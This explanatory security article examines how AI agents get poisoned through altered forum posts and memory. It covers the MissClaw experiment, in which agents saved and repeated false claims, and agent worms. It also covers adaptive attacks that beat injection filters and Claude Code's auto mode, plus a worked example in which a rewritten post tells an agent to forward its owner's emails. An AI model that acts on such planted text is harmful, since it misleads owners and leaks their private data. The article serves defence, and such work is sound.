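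In the first test, the question came in the same session. The highest overall rate of misled answers was 61%, for the bold agent, when a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it. Under the same conditions, the cheerful agent was misled 58% of the time, the curious and wise agents 50%, and the skeptical agent 17%. The average across all five was about 47%. The percentages are consistent with 36 answers per agent, so 61% would be about 22 misled answers.

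Access to web search made little difference in this test. The bold agent's overall rate stayed at 61%, and in finance it rose from 67% to 92%. A search could not have settled the finance questions directly, because the services were fictional. But public security advisories contained the right answers to the software questions, and the bold agent still got 58% of those wrong. Agents could choose whether to search, and some that searched still believed the post.

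### One doubtful comment

Zhang and colleagues also varied who had written the post and how other accounts responded, and found that agreement among the comments mattered more than the poster's authority. An ordinary member's post still often misled agents if every comment supported it, while a moderator's post had much less effect without that agreement. The researchers treated agreement as absent if even one comment expressed doubt, so a single sceptical comment may noticeably reduce how often agents are misled.

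Agreement is easy to fake on a site with free registration, because one person can run several accounts. An intruder who could edit comments as well as posts could fake it even more easily, by changing the one doubtful reply. Readers would then see unanimous support from accounts that had existed for some time. This is an inference from the result, since the experiment didn't include edited comments.

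### From the session to the file

In the second test, the researchers kept the moderator and the unanimous comments, gave each agent some unrelated tasks and then asked it to save what it had learned. They varied how firmly they asked. They then asked the question in a new session, without mentioning the forum. A third test repeated this with one false post among 20 in a feed that kept growing with ordinary posts.

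| Request to save | Saved, single post | Misled later, single post | Saved, one post in 20 | Misled later, one post in 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Polite request | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Direct instruction | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Request to review the whole session and update the memory file | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

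These are averages across the three areas, without web search. The study's best-known figures, 91% saved and 76% misled in a later session, both come from the bottom row. To get those figures, the researchers had to send the agent to one particular post, and the agent had to be explicitly asked to review the session. When the later session had web search, the 76% fell to 42%.

The zeros in the top row show that agents with nothing saved never gave the planted answer in a new session, so the saved notes probably caused the others to give it. The zeros are weaker evidence that an owner who never asks for anything to be saved is safe. They appear to represent 45 runs, and a true rate of about 6% would produce 45 clean runs one time in twenty. A longer session could also trigger the automatic save before compaction.

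Mixing the false post with 19 ordinary ones reduced the effect mainly by making agents less likely to save it. With the firmest request, about 13 of 45 runs saved the claim, compared with 41 when the agent read only the false post. The claim still misled the agent in roughly 8 of those 13 runs, compared with 34 of the 41. Finance was again the worst area, where agents saved the claim in 60% of runs and were misled in 33%.

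An agent on the real Moltbook could see far more than 20 posts between resets, which should further dilute the effect of a single false post. But an intruder with write access to every post could alter more than one in 20.

Useful notes that accumulate around a bad one in memory can also dilute its effect, but an owner can't rely on this for protection. *MemPoison* (2026) tested this dilution with GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B on two memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT. Increasing the history from 50 to 500 records lowered the paper's measure of corruption by 11 to 25 percentage points, but left it at 39% to 44%. A different method of searching the memory lowered it to about 21%.

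### Nothing for a command filter to find

The false posts in MissClaw contained no orders to an AI, no hidden text and no attempt to override anyone's instructions, so a filter looking for commands would have had nothing to flag. In a typical software case, a pinned post announced that a team had tested a new version and found it ready for production, and several people replied that it worked for them too.

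Some of the posts told other teams to adopt the version, which is about as close as they came to an instruction. But such advice is common on technical forums, and a filter strict enough to remove it would remove much of what makes the forum useful. The posts were dangerous because the recommended version had a security flaw, and a filter would have needed information about that flaw to identify them as dangerous.

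This also limits what the injection tests on newer models can show. Claude Opus 5 is very good at refusing instructions planted in a web page, but a false product review can mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. A more capable model might be better at checking the review's claims. The MissClaw experiment can't settle that, because all its agents used one fairly small model.

### How a claim loses its source

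When an owner asks an agent to look something up, the answer often includes a link, so the owner can see that the advice comes from a stranger on a forum and decide how much to trust it. Zhang and colleagues argue that owners lose this chance when the agent reads posts in the background, with nobody watching. The agent saves a claim without reliably noting its origin and later presents it as its own knowledge. They compare this to people who remember a rumour but forget that its source was unreliable.

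Summarising makes the loss more likely, because many agents store a short model-written note instead of the original text. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) studied notes made from hostile outside content. The part that triggers an action can survive in the note even when the suspicious wording and the source have gone. With notes written by Qwen2.5-14B, attacks succeeded in 93% of artificial test cases. In a separate set based on agents' recorded activity, attacks still succeeded 52% of the time after the researchers had filtered the content. By the time the content is filtered, the summary may already have removed the suspicious wording.

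TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a hypothetical example from the security company Forcepoint of how long the delay can be. An assistant reads a web page claiming that a certain company is the official provider for emergency travel bookings, and stores this as a fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the company. TechRadar also cautions that one well-known memory attack, which succeeded more than 70% of the time in tests, was tested under idealised conditions, and that researchers know much less about realistic ones.

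Restoring an altered post is an incomplete repair when an agent has noted the post's claim without its source. If Moltbook had restored the original wording and published a correction, an agent whose note named the post could have matched the note to the correction. An agent whose note contained only the claim would have had no particular reason to connect the two, and its owner might not have known there was anything to look for.

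### What OpenClaw has changed

Zhang and colleagues tested the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026, released four days before Moltbook opened. Their results therefore apply to software close to what visiting agents would have been running during the exposure, but they are a poor guide to OpenClaw today.

The first relevant change began on 16 February, when an OpenClaw issue proposed removing heartbeat turns from the session's transcript if the agent had found nothing to report. A later version did so. Zhang and colleagues considered this a partial fix because background reading still took place in the same session as the owner's conversation. Removing a turn also would not delete a note that the agent had already saved to a file.

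The August release went much further. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* describes a system that labels each memory entry by origin: the owner, the agent working from the owner's material, untrusted outside content, or the software's own instructions. Ordinary code assigns the labels and keeps them in database columns that the model can't change by writing something persuasive. Automatic consolidation never promotes untrusted entries to the long-term file, however often the agent looks them up. Heartbeat sessions can't produce candidates for that file.

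Once a tool reports that its result came from the network, OpenClaw now also labels everything the agent writes afterwards in that turn as untrusted. In an earlier version of the page, OpenClaw acknowledged that anything an agent wrote after reading a web page took on the trust level of whoever had sent the request.

On paper, this deals with much of what the MissClaw experiment found, particularly the move from the session to the long-term file. Several gaps remain:

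- The software relies on each tool to declare that its output came from the network. OpenClaw gives reading a local file as an example that carries no such label.
- The untrusted label stops applying to new text when the user sends the next message, although the post itself may still be in the session.
- Older files that the software hadn't been tracking keep their previous classification, so a false note from January would not automatically become suspect.
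- By default, the scheduled check that replaced the heartbeat still runs in the agent's main conversation, according to OpenClaw. The rules for long-term memory do little to stop a post from influencing answers in that same conversation.

OpenClaw's pages are also inconsistent about when daily notes load. *Memory architecture* states that they don't load at the start of a session, while *Memory overview* states that today's and yesterday's notes load when a user starts fresh. If they load, much depends on whether the software has labelled them correctly.

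According to OpenClaw's notes on related research, controlling promotion by source "does not establish immunity to every poisoning attack".

### Cleaning up one agent at a time

OpenClaw now has a command that deletes memories derived from a chosen session and stops the software from recreating them from the same transcript. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* explains that the command works on whole sessions, not individual facts. To remove one false claim, an owner would first have to find the session in which the agent read the post. The command would then delete every tracked memory derived from that session, including useful ones.

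It would also leave the original transcript in place, and could leave paraphrases that the software wasn't tracking, notes the agent wrote directly, backups, and copies held by other agents. OpenClaw warns that even if a search finds nothing more to delete, that doesn't prove everything related is gone.

Moltbook could restore a post for all future readers with a single edit, but it had no access to the memories of agents that had already read the altered version. Each agent's owner would have had to clean those up separately, assuming Moltbook could tell them which posts had changed and when.

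### When agents write back

An agent misled by a false claim on Moltbook can repeat it in a comment that other agents will read. That comment is a separate record in the content store, so restoring the original post doesn't change it. The comment also adds to the apparent agreement with the claim, and apparent agreement was the strongest influence in the MissClaw experiment. A few misled agents could therefore make the claim more convincing to the next ones. The experiment didn't test this, because the researchers wrote all the comments in advance.

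Deliberately hostile instructions can travel by the same route. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) showed on an isolated test network that instructions can spread from one OpenClaw agent to another without further action by the attacker.

The evidence from live platforms is weaker. Wiz described the spread of instructions between agents only as a possibility. Zenity Labs' test on the live site showed that one author can reach many agents, but not that those agents passed the instruction on. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash did pass its altered "constitution" to another agent, but on a server the researchers had set up.

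The spread of a false claim on a live forum could also be hard to recognise, because agents repeat one another's tips all the time. To trace the claim, an investigator would need to know what each agent had read before it posted, and most of those records are on the owners' own computers.

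## Protecting the store

Once agents have read an altered post, cleaning up means checking notes and sessions on their owners' computers. Blocking the edit in the database takes far less work. If the edit gets through, the platform can still record the change and raise an alarm, and a visiting agent's software can still reject the text.

### Refusing the write

Supabase controls access to a table with two checks. Grants determine whether a class of user can read, add, change or delete rows, and row-level security determines which rows. Supabase's *Securing your API* recommends using both on every table that a browser can reach.

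Supabase used to give new tables all four grants by default, even for anonymous visitors, so a developer who forgot row-level security, as Moltbook's probably did, left the table open for anyone to rewrite. In April, Supabase (2026) announced that new tables would have none of these grants until a developer added them. The change was due to reach new projects from 30 May and existing ones on 30 October. In November, Supabase's guide still described the old grants on existing projects, so some of those projects may not have received the change.

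Existing tables keep their grants, so Supabase's change would have helped Moltbook only if it had come before the site's tables were created. Supabase said it made the change because AI agents and scripts now create tables without a person reviewing them. The announcement doesn't mention Moltbook, and Supabase (2026) had already described a move towards safer defaults three weeks before the site opened.

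Under the new default, when a request fails for lack of a grant, the error message includes the grant that would fix it, and Supabase expects AI coding tools to use this hint to correct themselves. A tool that adds grants until the errors stop, without turning on row-level security, could recreate the old problem. But the hint covers only the missing permission, so a page that just displays posts should lead to a grant for reading.

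During an incident, an operator can revoke write grants on every table at once. According to an answer on Supabase's community site, this blocks writes through the public interface even where row rules are missing, but tables created later can still be open to writes. Moltbook could have done this at the start of its repair, instead of leaving posts open to writes for 75 minutes after the first fix.

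None of this stops someone who has a secret key that bypasses row-level security, or who exploits a flaw that makes the application itself issue the change, as at McKinsey. Attackers can also reach the store through agents' own database connections. *MAP* (2026), a study of such connections, notes that connectors meant only for reporting can hold credentials that also permit changes, especially when several services share an account.

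### Testing writes as well as reads

Faulty access rules are common in AI-written software. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found them in 64% of the applications it studied, where they made up 339 of 1,186 vulnerabilities.

Forum posts are meant to be readable by everyone, so tests of read access won't reveal whether strangers can rewrite them. Developers need to try adding, changing and deleting a post as an anonymous visitor, as its author and as another member. They should then check the post itself, because PostgreSQL can report success without changing anything when an access rule hides the row from an update.

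In April, Supabase added a testing tool that shows which rules apply when a developer runs a query as a particular user (*Feature Preview*, 2026). The tool handles only reads, because a test write could trigger other actions, such as a call to an outside service. As of 8 October, Supabase's *Changelog* (2026) listed no extension to writes. Developers can write their own tests using Supabase's *Advanced pgTAP Testing* guide and run them on a copy of the database where side effects do no harm.

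### Keeping instructions apart from content

D'Angelo advises companies to check whether they store prompts and access settings as ordinary editable database rows rather than as "governed configuration". A company could keep its system prompts with its code, require a second person to approve each change, and give the running application read-only access to them. With these controls, an intruder using Lilli's database connection could have read the prompts but not changed them. Moving prompts to another table achieves little if the same credential can write to both tables.

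A platform can protect its hosted checklist in the same way. Whoever controls the release process can still change the file, and the separation doesn't protect the material that a model reads alongside its instructions. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) notes that CodeWall's agent at McKinsey also reached 3.68 million chunks of documents that Lilli searched for answers. A colleague can review 95 prompt configurations, but millions of chunks are too many to check by hand. Wharton recommends version histories, integrity checks and a way to undo unauthorised changes for both the prompts and the document chunks.

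### A history that an intruder can't rewrite

If the application layer writes the edit history, an edit made directly in the database leaves no entry. The database itself therefore has to record the old text, the new text, the time and the account for each edit, in a log that an intruder cannot change.

A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a text, and changing even one letter produces a different fingerprint. In a chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash:

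hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches. Correcting that hash makes entry 41's hash wrong, and so on to the end of the chain. An intruder who can write to the whole history could recompute every hash from entry 40 onwards, so the operator also needs to send the latest hash regularly to a system the intruder can't reach. The recomputed chain won't match the hashes stored there.

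*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a simpler log in which each line carries a hash of only its own content. The hash would expose an accidental change, but anyone able to rewrite a line could also replace its hash, and deleting a whole line would leave the others valid.

An operator could also send every change to a second system as it happens. Supabase's changelog lists an early version of such a service, released in July. Daily backups are much less useful because they can miss an edit that an intruder soon undoes. The changelog also lists a timing fault, fixed in August, that could cause daily backups to be skipped without warning.

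### Alerts on edits that bypass the application

When a member edits a post, the application can log a request number and store the same number with the change in the database. A separate monitor can then compare the two records and raise an alert when a post changes without a matching request. Wiz's edit on Moltbook would have triggered this alert.

The monitor should check each edit, not just the account that made it, because a SQL injection can use the application's own account. A post made with a stolen agent token would still look normal. Routine maintenance also bypasses the application, so staff need to register it in advance. Otherwise it will trigger false alarms, and staff will soon learn to ignore the alerts.

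In November, Supabase released a trial version of logs that link events by request and by user, according to Releasebot's *Supabase Release Notes* (2026). The logs should make investigations easier, but the announcement doesn't mention alerts for edits that bypass an application. In July, Supabase had turned off connection logging by default for new projects and for existing ones on its two cheaper plans, to reduce clutter.

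Even a good alert comes after the edit, so agents can read the altered content before anyone repairs it. If 1,000 agents each check a platform every 30 minutes at evenly spread times, about 33 arrive each minute. A repair made five minutes after the edit would come after about 170 visits.

### How a signed post works

A digital signature lets the reader check a post without trusting the platform's database. The author signs the post with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the linked public key.

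1. **The author signs.** The author's software computes a hash of the text, the author's name, the post's ID and a version number, then signs it with the private key.
2. **The platform stores.** It keeps the signature with the post and never needs the private key.
3. **The reading agent verifies.** Its software recomputes the hash and checks the signature before passing the text to the model. It must get the public key from somewhere an intruder in the database can't change.

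If someone changes a word of a post in the database, the check fails and the software can discard the post. The model isn't involved, so nothing written in the post can influence that decision.

The agent's software also has to reject unsigned posts, or an intruder could remove the signature. Including the post's ID in the hash stops someone from passing off a signed text as a different post. But an older version of the same post would still have a valid signature, so the software needs a way to tell which version is current. Encryption Consulting suggests adding a trusted timestamp to signed prompts so that software can refuse old ones. That works better for instruction files than for forum posts, which can still be useful after a year.

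Even if posts are signed, an intruder could still delete one or change its votes to move it up the feed.

Signatures also don't help if someone steals the private key, because the thief can sign anything as the author and every check will succeed. If Moltbook's exposed database had held agents' private keys as well as their tokens, an intruder could have rewritten a post and signed the new version. Keeping the keys on owners' computers would avoid that, but a hostile post could still mislead an agent with access to its key into signing another hostile post.

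A genuine author can also write hostile text. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) cites reports that up to 47% of skills on ClawHub are malicious or have security problems, and all of these skills could be signed by the people who wrote them. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) compares trusting a skill because it is signed and cleared to assuming that a signed program contains no malware.

### Signatures already in use

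The chip company NVIDIA signs skills for agents. Its signatures use an open format from the Open Source Security Foundation and cover a skill's whole folder, including any scripts. NVIDIA warns that signing "does not prove a skill is safe," and its *Verify Signed Agent Skills* tells publishers to scan and review the folder before signing it. It also tells users to verify the copy they install. Strict verification fails if anyone has added a file.

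Users download the certificate for these checks from NVIDIA's skills repository, so someone who took over that repository could presumably replace both the certificate and the skills. A first-time user would probably not notice. A user who had already saved the genuine certificate would be better protected.

*Beyond Training* (2026) explains that Anthropic signs blocks of a model's reasoning so that, when a developer sends them back, its service can confirm that Claude produced them. Google does something similar and also covers tool requests. These signatures don't give an agent a general way to check who wrote a forum post. *Beyond Training* adds that a system outsiders could verify would need further specification.

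C2PA, a standard for recording the origin of digital content, is already used for AI-generated images. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that provenance can show where an agent came from but not why it acts as it does.

Much of the work on signing instruction files is still at the proposal stage. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes signed skills that an agent's software checks at installation, while *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) lists a signing system for skill registries as future work. Palxis Labs offers a small working example that rejects unsigned instructions by default. *GitSkills* (2026) found millions of skill files in public GitHub repositories and no central registry, which would make adoption hard to coordinate. There appears to be no common standard in use for signing the forum posts that agents read.

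### Pinning an instruction file

Signing lets an author publish a new version that agents will accept at once, whereas pinning keeps an agent on one version until its owner approves another.

To pin Moltbook's checklist, an owner would read it and have the agent's software save a copy and its hash. At each visit, the software would fetch the current file and compare hashes. If they differed, the agent would keep using the saved copy, and the software would show the owner what had changed. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* describes a similar check for installing agents' instruction files, which stops the installation if the hash is wrong.

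Pinning would address Willison's worry that the site's owner or an intruder might change the checklist, because even a change with the operator's genuine signature wouldn't alter the saved copy. ClawHub's *Molt Skills* includes a recommendation to pin or review the remote files. But in February, Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026) found that one version of the skill contained instructions for agents to overwrite their local copies with newly downloaded versions.

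Reviewing instruction files before an agent uses them delays updates. Moltbook changed its files six times in about five weeks, and an owner who reviewed them once a week would have received each change three and a half days late on average. Often that would hardly matter, but an agent using an old file after 25 February might have had no information about the maths puzzle and could have kept writing posts that nobody saw. The delay would be more serious if an update removed a dangerous instruction. An owner who approves every update without reading it still delays the updates but gains very little protection.

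The pin also has to be stored where the agent can't change it. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* puts a tamper-evident stamp on its list of approved files, but acknowledges that a hostile program running as the same user could read the key and forge the stamp. An OpenClaw agent with access to its owner's files might be able to do the same.

### Recovery after a write exposure

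Moltbook's known response was to repair the database and reset agents' keys. Tran reports that Moltbook said it had improved security since launch, mainly by fixing the database faults. Neither Moltbook nor Meta appears to have published a list of altered posts or announced signed posts or a protected edit history. A fuller recovery would also require finding out what content was changed and which agents read it.

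Suppose an intruder alters a popular post at 12:00 and the platform restores it at 13:15. A thousand agents each check the site every 30 minutes, at evenly staggered times. In those 75 minutes, half visit twice and half visit three times. If an agent has a one-in-ten chance of reading the post on each visit, about 230 agents will read the altered version at least once. If the agents checked every four hours instead, only about 310 would visit in that time, and about 31 would read it.

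The operator should first block further writes and save the logs, then find every record that changed. The search has to include other tables the intruder could have changed, since the first altered post to be noticed may not be the only one. A protected history would show the altered text and when the post was altered and restored. Without that history, a failed signature check could reveal the alteration only while the altered version was still in the store or in a saved copy.

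Next, the operator needs to know which agents fetched the post. Ordinary server logs may show that an agent loaded its feed, but not which posts it contained. If the platform also recorded which posts and versions it sent to each agent, the operator could narrow the search to the 230 agents that received the altered text. Otherwise, the operator would have to treat all 1,000 as possible readers.

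The platform can then look for unusual posts, votes and messages from those accounts. It should include activity after 13:15 because, as Tran notes, some injections take effect later. Only the owners can check their agents' mailboxes, files and saved notes. Wharton suggests asking whether an incident changed a model's behaviour and whether earlier outputs need rechecking.

To do this, owners would need the post's ID and the times from the platform. The notice should go to them directly and leave out the altered text, since sending that text to their agents would deliver the injection again. Owners also have a legal reason to want this information, because Digital Today reports that Moltbook's March terms make them fully responsible for what their agents do.

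Replacing credentials comes last in the investigation, but the platform should cancel any token the intruder could have read as soon as it has saved the logs. Owners must replace any keys for other services that were in exposed messages or that a misled agent might have disclosed. If the platform later restores its table of agents from a backup made before it cancelled the tokens, those tokens could start working again.

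## Limiting what an agent can do with what it has read

Even a well-protected store will contain some hostile text, since members can post it under their own names, and some models will follow it. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* calls even a 1% attack success rate a "meaningful risk". OpenAI advises companies to use controls that "remain effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned". Such controls limit what an agent can do after its model has followed instructions in a hostile post.

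Suppose Maya's agent can read a cycling club's public forum, read her email and send messages. She asks it to find the meeting place for Sunday's ride and send it to her friend Tom. An intruder has rewritten the organiser's post about the ride. The post still gives a meeting place, but it now also contains an instruction for any agent that reads it to send its owner's recent emails to an outside address.

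If the agent's actions aren't limited, the attack fails only if the model doesn't follow the post's instructions. If it does follow them, the agent opens Maya's mailbox, sends the emails to the stranger and then messages Tom. Since Tom still gets the meeting place on time, Maya may not notice that anything else happened.

### Asking the owner

Many agents ask their owner before taking an action with consequences. Maya's agent would ask once before messaging Tom and again before emailing the stranger. If she reads the second request properly, she will refuse it and the attack will fail. But the agent can't finish the job while she is asleep, and she has to read every request.

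People seem to be bad at catching dangerous actions when an agent asks for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the figure is weak evidence by itself. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

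The testers worked in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than with their own files. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these prompts. But the decline over a session fits the idea that people stop reading. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that "confirmation fatigue is real" while doubting some of the company's other claims.

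Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that people can exercise judgement when an agent asks them rarely and about something they understand, though plans may simply be easier to disagree with. Many users would rather not be asked at all. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

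### Filters and attackers who adapt

A filter is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that checks what an agent reads for injections or its planned actions for danger. Fatigue doesn't affect it, but an attacker can test attacks on it beforehand.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop users getting round a model's own rules. In the original tests of most of these defences, attack success rates were near zero, but those tests usually used a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead used attackers that revise their text after seeing how the defence responds, and their success rate was above 90% against most of the 12.

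Four of the defences were filters. The adaptive attacker beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. Another defence marks parts of the prompt to help the model keep to its task. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every case the study evaluated.

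These tests were demanding for the filters because the automated attacker had plenty of computing power and could see each filter's confidence score. Someone who alters a forum post gets no such feedback from strangers' agents. But all the filters except Google's Model Armor were publicly available, so an attacker could practise on a copy first. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, but making them much stricter would block more harmless text, because many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary notes about office procedure.

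### The Auto Mode dispute

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with filters on what the agent reads and what it does. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. The company reported that auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, including 800 that a person had approved. People caught six that auto mode missed.

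Anthropic commissioned a prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs. It covered 72 scenarios with ten attempts at each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with a similar automatic reviewer.

The zero is weak evidence that auto mode stops attacks, because almost none succeeded without it. With neither auto mode nor any permission checks, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer ones.

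In a pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the action filter more directly by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The filter missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic says the attacks were designed to find the filter's weaknesses, so the miss rate should be lower in ordinary use.

On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, his main attack worked in three of five runs, and two versions of a second attack worked in three and four of five. Rehberger noted that these were small samples and not a general success rate. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%, but even 15% would be a serious weakness in a default setting.

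The two results are consistent, because Rehberger looked for an attack that would work against this particular product. An attacker who wants a company's files will do the same.

*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* treats Anthropic's response to Rehberger as more useful than the attack, because the response showed that most developers had been relying on the wrong layer of protection. Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August announcement that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves. In October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

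Auto mode is probably safer than a tired person clicking "yes", which was Anthropic's main claim, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Two and a half weeks before Rehberger's report, Willison had asked for more independent confirmation of the zero. He doubted that any version of auto mode could catch a malicious software package presented as a routine setup step, and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

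### Which abilities to combine

Willison had given developers a simple version of that advice in 2025. He used the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. When an agent has all three, as Maya's does, an attacker's text can make it collect private data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this, even if the model treats the attacker's text as legitimate.

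The trifecta covers only stolen data, but an agent that can't reach any secrets could still delete a file or buy something. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (31 October 2025) broadens the third ability from communicating to communicating or changing things. Under the rule, quoted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of the three abilities within a session until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, according to a separate summary of Meta's proposal, also titled *Agents Rule of Two*.

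Maya could apply the rule by giving up one ability.

| Ability removed | What the altered post could still do | Useful work lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading untrusted text | Nothing, because the agent never sees it | Finding the meeting place, and reading emails from strangers |
| Reading email and other private data | Make the agent send Tom or anyone else a false or hostile message | Checking whether Tom has already replied |
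| Sending messages and making changes | Mislead Maya through the agent's summary | Messaging Tom, although the agent could draft the message for her |

The option in the first row restricts the agent more than it might seem to, because anyone can send Maya an email. Blocking the forum isn't enough if the agent still reads her whole inbox. The agent would have to read only messages from senders she trusts, and an attacker could still take over those senders' accounts.

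As the second row shows, an agent with no private data that reads a forum and posts on it can still pass a hostile instruction to other agents. It is therefore too generous to call every pair of abilities safe, as a diagram described by Conffab does. Evoke Security (2025), a company that writes about agent security, thinks the rule is a step in the right direction but has "faulty logic", and points to Meta's own example of an email agent. Meta itself warned against treating the rule as sufficient.

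An owner can apply both rules without understanding how a model works, but the rules are crude. They forbid Maya's original request, although sending a friend the location of a public meeting place is harmless.

### Reading in a separate session

The Rule of Two applies to each session, so an owner can keep all three abilities by dividing them between sessions. One session could read the forum at each heartbeat, without access to email or the ability to send anything. Maya would give her own requests to another session, which could use her mailbox but would never load the forum. The altered post could then put hostile instructions into the first session without reaching her email.

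The separation holds only while no text passes between the sessions. If the reading session saves a note and the other session later loads it, text from the post can reach the session with mailbox access, even though each session on its own may appear to obey the rule. Much the same thing happened in the MissClaw experiment, where agents saved false claims from a forum and repeated them in later sessions.

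Maya could stop the notes from crossing, but then her agent couldn't use anything it had learned on the forum. A less drastic solution is to let the notes cross with labels recording where they came from, and to restrict what the agent can do after reading them.

### Biba's rule

This idea is much older than language models. In 1977, Kenneth Biba of the American research organisation MITRE described several rules for protecting the integrity, or trustworthiness, of data. An earlier model by Bell and LaPadula prevented secret information from flowing to people without clearance. Biba was concerned with how unreliable information could affect important records.

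Under one of his rules, a program's trust level falls to that of the least trusted thing it has read, and it can't change anything above its current level. For example, once a payroll program has opened a file that anyone could edit, it can no longer change salaries. The rule applies whether or not the file contained anything harmful, so nobody has to judge that. *SPA* (2026) applies the idea to agents that keep working across many requests. Its principle is that low-integrity data should not influence actions that require higher-integrity inputs.

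Information-flow control puts this into practice with labels. In its simplest form, T means trusted and U means untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted:

T ⊔ U = U

The join, written ⊔, gives the label for combined data. Any token in a model's context can affect its output, so the cautious choice is to label the whole output with the join of all the labels in the context. A single untrusted post in the context then makes the whole output untrusted (U).

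A second label records who may read the data. If Maya, Tom and Ana may read one document, and Tom, Ana and Raj may read another, only Tom and Ana may read text based on both. The list of permitted readers can shrink but not grow as the agent reads more.

Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two basic policies:

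- **Trusted action.** An agent can take an action with consequences only if everything that influenced the decision was trusted.
- **Permitted flow.** An agent can send data only to people who may read it.

If Maya's agent uses the first policy, reading the altered post makes its context untrusted, so the software blocks it from sending her emails to the stranger. This protects the mailbox even if the model is completely fooled. But the software also blocks the agent from sending Tom the meeting place, so Maya doesn't get what she asked for.

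A developer could instead let the agent send a message if it satisfies either policy. An agent that had read only the public forum could then message Tom, because the information is public. Once it had also read Maya's email, it couldn't send Tom anything, even the meeting place, without her approval. This protects her secrets, but a hostile post could still make an agent that had read only the forum send public text, including spam, to anyone.

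### Keeping the post away from the planner

The agent can do more under these policies if the model that chooses its actions never receives the post. Willison proposed this in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern. A privileged model plans and has access to tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

Two systems from 2025 combine this pattern with labels. In one, Google DeepMind's CaMeL, the privileged model writes its whole plan in advance as a short program in a restricted form of Python. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an interpreter then runs the program and tags each value with its source and permitted readers. When the program requests a tool, a policy checks the request, its inputs and their tags, then allows or denies it.

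*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains what CaMeL adds to an ordinary sandbox, which restricts an agent to a list of permitted tools. If the list includes email, a hijacked agent can still send secrets in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that particular message because of where its contents came from.

Costa and colleagues developed the other system, FIDES, at Microsoft. Its planning model chooses one step at a time, and the software stores untrusted results in variables, which work like sealed envelopes. The planner can pass an envelope to a tool without seeing what is inside. Maya's request would go as follows:

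1. The planner receives her request, which counts as trusted, and asks for the organiser's post.
2. The software fetches the post, puts it in an envelope and tells the planner only the envelope's name.
3. The planner asks the quarantined model to extract the meeting place. The post may fool this model, but it has no access to Maya's email and can't send anything.
4. The software puts the quarantined model's answer in a second envelope.
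5. The planner asks to send the contents of that envelope to Tom. Maya chose both the action and the recipient, so a policy that checks only those two things allows it.

The instruction to forward Maya's emails never reaches the planner. However, the intruder still controls the text in the second envelope and could send Tom to the wrong car park. A stricter policy could require the message's contents to be trusted too, but then the agent couldn't pass on anything from the forum.

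Some tasks don't fit this arrangement. If Maya asks the agent to do whatever the organiser wants riders to do, the planner has to read the post. CaMeL's plan can't depend on what its tools return. FIDES lets the planner read the post, but the planner's context then becomes untrusted and it is no longer allowed to act.

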